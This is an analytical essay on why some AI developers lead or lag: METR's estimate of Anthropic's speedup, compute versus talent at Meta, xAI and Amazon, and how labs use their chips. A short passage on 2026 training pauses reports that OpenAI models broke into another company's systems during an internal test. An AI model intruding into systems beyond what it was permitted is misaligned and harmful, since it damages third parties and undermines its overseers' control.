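METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed outside look at how this works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica adds that METR had staff surveys and results for unreleased models.

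The main measure was Anthropic's capability index, AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

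Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic had earlier published a speedup estimate of about 1.7, and that data from recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup. Readers cannot check either claim, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to separate the effect of labour from that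 of compute.

METR took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's contribution. These precautions are sensible, but they don't replace the redacted evidence. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The cause of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that one of the policy's thresholds requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI to be plausibly the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold.

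If AI labour alone caused the doubling, it must have sped researchers up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms used to account for two-thirds of progress and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that some Anthropic staff report.

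### How much of the speedup came from research compute?

Tadepalli thinks this reasoning is incomplete because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in research compute.

In Greenblatt's formula, the value of an extra chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI effectively doubles a company's labour by making its researchers more productive, each chip becomes more useful because the researchers have more ideas waiting to be tested. If chips still cost the same and further progress is worth as much as before, the company should keep buying chips until its research compute has doubled too.

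Progress then doubles. AI labour alone would have raised it by 46 percent, and the extra chips alone by 37 percent. On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of the gain comes from AI labour and 45 percent from compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applies this split to METR's estimate. Of the 80 percent that METR credited to AI, it attributes 44 points to AI labour and 36 to research compute. The remaining 20 percent comes from other causes.

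Comments from Anthropic's staff make this plausible. Barlark quotes one researcher who said they were now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. Others described trying many more experiments at once.

The weakest assumption is that chips still cost the same. Anthropic has to rent extra capacity in a tight market or divert it from customers and training runs. If each additional chip costs more than the last, Anthropic will buy fewer, and AI labour's share of the credit will be larger. But for that share to reach 80 percent, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled.

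That seems too steep. If research compute had grown as much as Anthropic's total compute expense, which nearly quadrupled in a year, the cost of an additional chip would have had to rise about sixfold. Chip rents rose in 2026, but by far less. Rents understate the shortage for a company that cannot get chips at any price, so the answer could lie between Tadepalli's estimate and METR's.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips. In that sense AI caused the whole gain, and METR's 80 percent could be right. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if the lab could not get the chips.

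Tadepalli's argument would also help explain why estimates of the labour speedup differ so much. If research compute stayed on its old path, Greenblatt's formula implies that making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 5.3 times the labour. If compute rose in step with labour, 2.5 times the labour would be enough, which matches Kwa's central estimate. The match may be a coincidence, because Kwa looked only at coding in the second quarter and METR's figures run to October. But it suggests that Anthropic could have doubled its pace without the tenfold gain in labour that Cotra infers, provided it also had enough chips to test its researchers' ideas.

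## Why have some heavily funded developers fallen behind?

Meta, xAI and Amazon have each controlled hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but all three have spent long periods behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their hardware. People who think talent matters more than compute often cite companies like these. However, the three cases are not equally good evidence, because a company can own many chips and use few of them for its best model.

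### From a company's chips to one model

A technology company divides its chips among cloud customers, advertising systems, experiments and training runs. If two companies use the same kind of chip for the same number of weeks, the effective compute behind a model is proportional to:

chips owned × share used to train the model × utilisation × efficiency of methods

Suppose a rich company owns 600,000 chips but trains its new model on only 5 percent of them, at 20 percent utilisation and with methods half as efficient as a smaller rival's. The rival rents 100,000 chips and trains its model on 40 percent of them, at 40 percent utilisation. The rich company has six times as many chips, but the rival trains its model with more than five times as much effective compute. These figures are invented, but real developers differ in the same ways.

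### Meta

Meta had plenty of chips before it fell behind. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Its models were also close to the frontier. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a public closed model reached the same score and the open-weight model's release, using scores from an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. By this measure Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was 71 days behind.

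Llama 4 followed in April 2025. Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. The parameter and token counts below come from Meta, and the last column is six times the product of the two counts.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
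| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | over 30 trillion | over 5.2 × 10^25 |

Meta trained Maverick, the stronger of the two released models, with about a seventeenth of the compute it used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reports that training took 2.4 million chip-hours, which 350,000 H100s could supply in seven hours. This figure understates the compute behind Maverick, because Meta trained it partly on Behemoth's outputs. Still, the model that disappointed people in April 2025 used very little of Meta's computing power.

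Meta entered a special chat version of Maverick in LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous models, and it came second. The version Meta released came 32nd. Fortune (2026) reports that critics accused Meta of manipulating test results, and that a former Meta executive denied having trained models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different tests to get better results. This is compatible with the denial, which concerned only the training data.

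A lack of compute is a weaker explanation for Behemoth's problems, since Meta used about 2.5 times as much to train it as the estimate for GPT-4. Meta postponed the model, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed one. *Meta Superintelligence* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) blames several technical decisions. To save computation on long texts, Meta had split them into blocks and limited the model's ability to look back across the boundaries, which made long chains of reasoning harder. It had also changed how the model assigns tokens to experts partway through training, and switched to data from its own web crawler, which the team struggled to clean. SemiAnalysis thought Meta lacked leaders who could choose between competing research directions. If this account is right, more chips would not have corrected these mistakes and would have made them more expensive.

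Zuckerberg responded with an expensive hiring campaign. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new effort. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new division, Superintelligence Labs, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. At $2 an hour each, about 800,000 H100 chips could have been rented for a year with the $14.3 billion. The investment bought a stake in a data company as well as people, but Zuckerberg evidently did not think Meta's greatest need was chips.

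The new division's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points on the company's Intelligence Index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that it was strong on some health and image tests but weak at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. Meta presented Muse Spark as proof that its redesign worked and as a basis for larger models.

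Artificial Analysis regularly replaces the tests in its index, so scores from different versions are not comparable. In July, The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less* reported a score of 51 for the updated Muse Spark 1.1. This was a gain of eight points in three months on the version of the index then in use, although the original Muse Spark's score on an earlier version was slightly higher than 51. The new model tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the three models ahead of Muse Spark in April.

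Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October. On the version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced later that month, Muse Wonder Full came first on one of nine tests, which covers professional work with PDF documents. Its overall score was at most 50, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with scores of up to 58, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. So Meta has recovered from Llama 4 but has not caught up with the leaders. A Meta employee had told Axios much the same in August.

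It is hard to say how much of this recovery came from the hiring, because Meta also increased its compute. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a complete overhaul that began 14 months earlier, and says the company trained the new models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. For a given score on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in later training, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta credits this improvement to larger and stronger base models. If that explanation is correct, larger base models make later training more widely useful.

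The timing suggests that better methods came before the additional compute. Muse Spark put Meta in fourth place among developers before the company had trained the larger base models behind Muse Wonder. In October, after training them, Meta was still no higher than fourth. The new staff therefore probably did much to get Meta back into contention, while the additional compute helped it keep up with rivals who were also improving. Meta hasn't published Muse Spark's training compute, so this is a guess.

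### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI put far more compute into its models than Meta put into Maverick. It opened its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis in 2024. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

xAI has not published its training compute, but Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 24 times the estimate for GPT-4, and five times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within. At the utilisation and price assumed earlier, a run of that size would cost about $1.1 billion.

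xAI's compute seemed to help at first. Grok 4 ranked first on the Intelligence Index with 73 points, against 70 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 narrowly overtook it a month later. According to a copy of the rankings in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), by 7 June 2026 xAI's Grok 4.3 ranked twelfth with 53.2 points, while the leading model had 61.4. Three Chinese developers ranked higher than xAI, including MiniMax, which had a far smaller compute budget.

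Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The hardware may have been part of the problem. Colossus 1 contained several types of chip, which made it a poor fit for training Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In a large training run, all the chips normally have to finish one step before any can start the next, so fast chips wait for slow ones. Mixed clusters are better suited to serving customers than to training, because different groups of chips can answer requests independently.

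The French trade publication ActuIA gives a utilisation rate of 11 percent for xAI's Grok training. At that rate, the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 would do about as much useful work as 60,000 similar chips at 40 percent, roughly the rate Meta reported for Llama 3. If utilisation was as low in 2025, the estimate of Grok 4's training compute may be too high, because outsiders usually have to infer it from the number of chips and the length of the run.

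SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer cluster, Colossus 2, when SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, according to a post by Musk quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). CIO and Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion* says SpaceX leased it because people were using Grok less and expensive hardware was standing idle, though both explanations could be true.

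The lease also made financial sense. SpaceX had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion on AI in the first quarter of 2026, against revenue of about $800 million, according to a company filing cited by ActuIA. In August, it reported quarterly AI revenue of $2.561 billion, which Wallstreetcn links to selling computing power to Anthropic. A lab whose researchers badly needed more chips would have been reluctant to give up so many, even old and awkward ones. But SpaceX was about to go public and had good reason to want the income, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to CIO and Leader.

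SpaceXAI caught up even after giving up Colossus 1. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August. That was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, behind only two Anthropic models at 63 and 62, and 23 points above Grok 4.3 on the same version of the index. Grok 4.6 also cost much less to use than those rivals. As with Meta, several things changed at once. SpaceX had meanwhile agreed to buy Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, for $60 billion, and Axios attributes the comeback to spending on talent, infrastructure and acquisitions.

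The recovery may not have lasted. Musk predicted in August that the next model, Grok 4.7, would beat every model then available, but no Grok model was among the top six in the October index.

Of the three companies, xAI is the best counterexample to the idea that the largest training run produces the best model. It trained on at least as much compute as its rivals, held first place for about a month, and then fell behind companies with much smaller budgets. Newer and more uniform hardware may have contributed as much to its later recovery as better research did, so the recovery is not clear evidence that talent matters more than compute.

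### Amazon, Microsoft and Apple

Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and designs its own AI chips, Trainium, but much of its computing capacity serves other companies' models. In 2025 it opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, in which it has invested billions of dollars. *Anthropic Just Signed A Compute Deal With Elon Musk's SpaceX* (2026), from the investment newsletter Markman Capital Insight, also lists an agreement between Amazon and Anthropic for 5 gigawatts of capacity, about 17 times that of the Colossus 1 data center.

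Amazon's own models have received less attention. Amazon (2025) promoted its Nova 2 models mainly for their performance at a given price. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Raschka.

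Ergo's training compute is not public, but the model's size allows a rough estimate. If Amazon trained it on 40 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Scout, pretraining took about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the estimate for GPT-4. The token count is a guess, and reinforcement learning would add to the total. But to reach 10^26 FLOP by pretraining alone, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens, several times as many as any developer has disclosed.

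Raschka puts Ergo about six months behind the frontier. On 3 December, Ergo scored 323 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Another Anthropic model had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier. The best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. These figures count only publicly available models, so the gap to the leading labs' private models was probably larger. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came 32nd overall on a separate index of agentic work.

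Results that Amazon (2026) published show that the gap depends greatly on the task:

| Test | Ergo | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's private, very long tasks | 20.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, public research tasks | 21.3 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

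On the public coding test, Ergo looks like a frontier model, but on very long tasks it succeeds less than a third as often as Fable 5.2, as one would expect if small differences in reliability accumulate over many steps. Ergo is also well behind on Amazon's private tasks, which Amazon considers the most objective measure because it keeps them out of the training data. It trails there even though the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, which might be expected to favour its model.

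Amazon says it designed Ergo to be fast, cheap and easy for customers to control. On the private coding tasks, it averaged $1.41 and 14 minutes per task. This emphasis may be a convenient way to present a model that could not match the leaders, but it also fits Amazon's business. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) quotes Peter DeSantis, Amazon's head of models and chips, promising to adapt other companies' models to run quickly on Amazon's newest chip. Amazon earns money from its chips whichever model customers choose, so it has less reason than Anthropic to reserve them for its own model. Ergo's distance from the frontier is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon's researchers could do with an Anthropic-sized budget.

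Microsoft and Apple relied even more on other developers. Both could have afforded a frontier training run but chose to buy access to other companies' models. By August 2025 Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI, according to GeekWire, and had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's programming interface on its cloud. That month it announced its own model, MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100s. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 chips of that generation in 2024, so the model used the equivalent of about 3 percent of that year's purchases. Apple gave Siri access to OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2024, then announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini.

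### If they had compute and still lagged, does compute decide?

Heavily funded developers that fell behind had often probably not trained their models with as much compute as the leaders, so their cases don't show that compute isn't decisive. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple had money, and Amazon and Microsoft also had enormous numbers of chips, but all three probably never used as much compute on one of their own models as the leaders did. Meta's Maverick was also trained with little compute. Only Behemoth and the Grok models were large training runs with disappointing results, and Grok 4 was disappointing only after its first month.

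Even those examples show only that compute is not sufficient to lead the field. Evidence that it isn't necessary would be a lab that led without much compute. In October 2026, the top six models on the Intelligence Index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all among the largest users of AI compute. A list of rich companies that fell behind leaves out these three, so it can't show how much compute improves a company's chances.

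Some heavily funded developers would fall behind even if compute matters a great deal. Suppose two equally skilled developers each train one model, and efficiency varies as widely as the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A developer with five times as much compute as the other will still have the worse model about 22 percent of the time. With ten times as much, the figure is about 13 percent. These are probably overestimates for flagship models, because the 41-fold spread includes small and specialised ones. Still, a few expensive disappointments are compatible with Epoch AI's view that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, even though the best models don't always use the most training compute.

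The cases are much stronger evidence against ranking developers by the number of chips they own. By that ranking, Amazon should be well ahead of Moonshot, and xAI should not have fallen behind MiniMax. The cases also suggest that whether compute or talent limits a company's progress can change quickly. In early 2025, Meta seems to have had more chips than its researchers could use well. After it hired new people and rebuilt its methods, larger training runs became a good investment again.

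Wealth gave Meta and xAI a second chance. A small lab that had spent most of its money on a model like Behemoth might have closed, whereas Meta could pay for new staff and a larger data centre. But developers could also recover without such wealth in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Meta and SpaceXAI had come within ten points of first place since early June, as had two much poorer Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai.

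## How much depends on how a lab is organised?

Google invented the transformer, designs its own AI chips and employs many of the field's best-known researchers. Yet it has had to catch up with much smaller companies twice since 2022. People in the industry often blame this kind of failure on execution, meaning how well a company uses its chips and researchers to build models.

### Measuring execution

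The word is slippery, so it is safest to tie it to things that somebody could record:

- how close the chips come to their peak speed, and how much of the time they are running
- how often training runs fail or stop, and how much work that costs
- which experiments get compute
- how long a good research result takes to reach a product
- how reliably the lab's data and tests show which of two models is better

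Google's engineers have a formula for the part that concerns chips. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply three fractions:

productive share = scheduling × runtime × program

The scheduling fraction is the share of time for which a job has all the chips it needs. The runtime fraction is the share of that time in which the job makes progress, rather than starting up, saving its work or recovering from a fault. The program fraction is the job's speed while it is running, divided by the hardware's theoretical maximum.

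Because the fractions multiply, moderate weaknesses add up quickly. Suppose that two labs, Cedar and Elm, each have 100,000 H100 chips:

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation while running | 40% | 25% |
| Uptime | 90% | 70% |
| Useful share of peak compute | 36% | 17.5% |
| Time to train on 10^26 FLOP | 33 days | 67 days |

Cedar gets about twice as much useful compute as Elm from the same chips. To keep up, Elm would have to rent another 106,000 chips, which would cost about $1.9 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour. That is a large advantage between close rivals, but it would not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

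The formula also doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing. A lab could keep every chip busy for two months and produce a model that nobody wants.

### What training logs reveal

Large training runs often break down. Because the chips work in step, one faulty chip can stop thousands of others, and the run has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. If a run saves every hour and fails every three hours, each failure loses half an hour of work on average, or a sixth of the run's time, before counting the restart.

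Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, 419 of them unexpected. About 78 percent of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene heavily only three times. Meta still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training, at 38 to 43 percent utilisation.

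Google calls this measure goodput. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) explains that a system that spends 10 percent of its time recovering from failures keeps 90 percent of its normal throughput. For its first Gemini models, Google kept spare copies of the model in memory so that a run could restart from an intact one. *Gemini* (2023) reports that goodput on the largest job rose from 85 to 97 percent. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a run could continue with fewer chips after a local failure, which shortened the interruption from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds.

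Labs learn these techniques quickly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that lost a lot of progress to restarts. When it trained a model with 123 billion parameters a month later, it saved its work more often and lost much less. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a figure of 97 percent effective training time for ByteDance over three months on 9,600 chips.

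Hardware failures become a problem again on larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. With 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes and restarting the whole run takes 10, which leaves only 8 minutes for training. Meta's engineers split the chips into groups that each train a copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. This raised effective training time from 44 to 80 percent, so the same chips did 1.8 times as much work.

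Less experienced developers can lose more time even on a short run. Reflection, a start-up that two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, pretrained its first open-weight model in 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 103 recoveries and a goodput of 77 percent for the run. At 95 percent, Reflection would have finished about four days earlier.

Established labs that publish uptime figures mostly report 90 to 97 percent on clusters of up to about 32,000 chips, so uptime at that scale can explain only a small part of any gap between them. Utilisation varies more. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also cites 55.2 percent for ByteDance, about a third higher than Meta's rate for Llama 3. xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia chips, reached only 11 percent. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites a researcher at a rival who said most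 of xAI's competitors struggle to get above 40 percent.

These percentages are not fully comparable. If xAI's figure covers all of its chips, it includes idle periods, some of them necessary, in which researchers study their results and decide what to try next.

High uptime also doesn't guarantee a good model. Meta's job on 32,000 chips trained a model with 2 trillion parameters, which matches Meta's public description of Behemoth. If it was Behemoth, the hardware ran almost perfectly during training, but Meta still postponed the model. Meta's mistakes were in its choice of design and data, and no measure of chip efficiency would have revealed them.

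### The training pauses of 2026

Some interruptions come from the models' behaviour rather than the hardware. During an internal test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. When OpenAI published the statement in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that engineers had not yet moved to safer systems.

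Losing two weeks is equivalent to 10 percent downtime over 20 weeks. The new safeguards also use compute continuously. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent of the compute used to run the monitored models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks that failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

It is hard to say whether a pause counts as bad execution. If labs were judged only by weeks lost, a reckless lab would rank above one that stopped to fix a dangerous fault. But better security beforehand might have made the pause unnecessary, which is why Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not slow a lab much overall.

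The pauses also had little visible effect on who was ahead. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own security incidents. Since both leaders paused, neither gained much on the other, and the two together still held the top five places on the Intelligence Index in October.

### Google's fall and recovery

Google's first problem was getting research into a product. According to SemiAnalysis's *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind had a chatbot a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Google would not release it for fear of disrupting its main business. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

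In 2023 Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had given out compute in very different ways. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes an internal market at Brain, where researchers received credits and bought chip time at prices that moved with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. DeepMind was run more from the top down.

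Brain's market for chips suited many small, independent projects, and the transformer needed only eight chips. The market was probably a poor way to gather thousands of chips for one enormous model. After the merger, Gemini took priority. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one large training run in 2024, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

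Concentrating resources seemed to work, though it took two and a half years. Gemini 3 Pro overtook every OpenAI model on the Intelligence Index in November 2025. *Google is back on top* (Praas, Ríos and Balland, 2025) describes this as a first for Google. OpenAI then declared a code red of its own. In early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led the index with 57 points, four more than Anthropic's best model, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

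The disadvantage of central control is that a wrong priority affects the whole company. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had failed to prioritise coding in the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Google was trying to unite its scattered coding projects. Gemini 3.5 Pro then missed planned release dates in June and July. Kan and colleagues say Google quietly cancelled it, and in August they ranked Gemini eighth or ninth.

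Google's researchers also complained that they could not get chips. Dai wanted to work on how models understand images, concluded that Google would not provide enough compute, and left to found a company. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of Reflection's founders, thought Google gave too little compute to training after pretraining. Wallstreetcn relays a report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes moved compute to projects he considered important.

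Google was meanwhile selling chips to its competitors. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20 percent of the Google-designed chips shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, not counting the chips Anthropic rents. A lack of compute therefore limited many researchers at Google, but the company could have eased the shortage by selling fewer chips.

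Whether that was a mistake depends on what Google wants. Its cloud business grew 82 percent in a quarter, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI even without a frontier model. The complaints also deserve some skepticism, because Dai and Antonoglou now run start-ups, which gives them a reason to describe Google as a hard place to do research. Google says it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its most important priorities.

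On 5 August 2026, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over from him. Jeff Dean, a senior leader of Google's AI work, left to start a company. A Google spokesperson said Hassabis's and Dean's moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

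Two days after the announcement, Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had zero chance of leading again. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. It scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Argon上线，谷歌重回第一梯队，但员工争议与成本窗口并存* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that some employees found the model less impressive in use than on benchmarks. Google executives called this inaccurate. Argon did not take first place, so the forecast that DeepMind would not lead again could still prove right, but the judgement that Google had left the frontier looks premature.

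The new leadership probably deserves little of the credit for Argon. Google released it only ten weeks after announcing the change, and had said by the end of August that it was already training Gemini 4. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* also cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had handed daily operations to Kavukcuoglu about a year earlier. If so, Kavukcuoglu ran DeepMind when it took the lead, fell behind and recovered.

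### Productivity differences between ordinary firms

Firms with similar resources can produce very different amounts. According to Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 1.9 times as much as the plant at the 10th with the same measured inputs. Cedar's advantage over Elm is about that size. The 41-fold spread among models from one AI developer is far larger, though not all of it reflects execution.

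In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen studied how management relates to performance at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it tracks production, sets targets and deals with poor performance. The interviewers did not know how well the firm was doing financially, and the managers did not know they were being scored. Firms with higher scores tended to be more productive and more profitable.

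This correlation does not prove that good management makes firms successful, because successful firms may find it easier to afford good management. Bloom and other colleagues later ran an experiment in which consultants helped randomly chosen Indian textile plants adopt better practices. Productivity at those plants rose 17 percent in the first year, compared with the control group.

These results make it more plausible that organisation matters in AI too, especially for routine work. Recording faults and removing their causes is much the same job in a data centre as in a weaving plant. Choosing research directions is different, because nobody has a checklist of practices that Google could have used in 2025 to foresee how important coding would become. A 17 percent gain would also be small next to the differences in compute between many AI developers, and there are too few frontier labs to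 repeat the 2007 study on them.

### Is execution just a name for what is left over?

Economists measure productivity as the output left over after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and other inputs. In 1956, Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a measure of our ignorance. Execution can become the same kind of leftover if people say a lab executed well or badly whenever it does better or worse than its chips and staff would predict. The "secret sauce" that Mertens and colleagues estimate for each developer has this problem, because it could include private data, secret algorithms, distillation or an error in the compute estimate.

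Cultural explanations are particularly easy to fit once the result is known. Kan and colleagues blame Google's decline on a bureaucratic, slow and timid culture. But Google presumably had much the same culture in November 2025, when they thought its model was arguably the best in the world. A culture that hardly changed might lower a company's average performance over many years, but it can't explain why Google went from first place to eighth or ninth and then back to the leading group in less than a year.

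Claims about execution are more convincing when someone measures execution before the results are known. An outside evaluator could record labs' goodput, how they divide compute between projects and how long they take to turn research results into products, then use those figures to predict which lab will improve most per dollar spent. If the predictions were no better than ones based on chips and headcount, execution would add nothing.

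Labs could use a similar method to test how well they choose experiments. Researchers would write down how much they expected each proposal to help before managers chose which ones to fund. The lab would also run a random sample of the rejected proposals. If those were as useful as the ones managers had picked, the selection process would be adding very little.

Execution is also hard to separate from talent, since skilled engineers had to write Meta's recovery software. The best evidence would come from the same people working with the same chips under different rules. Google's 2023 merger came fairly close, because it changed how existing researchers got compute. But Google's chip supply, its rivals and the models it was building all changed over the same years, so even that case can't isolate the effect of organisation.

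## Do leads move when leading researchers change firms?

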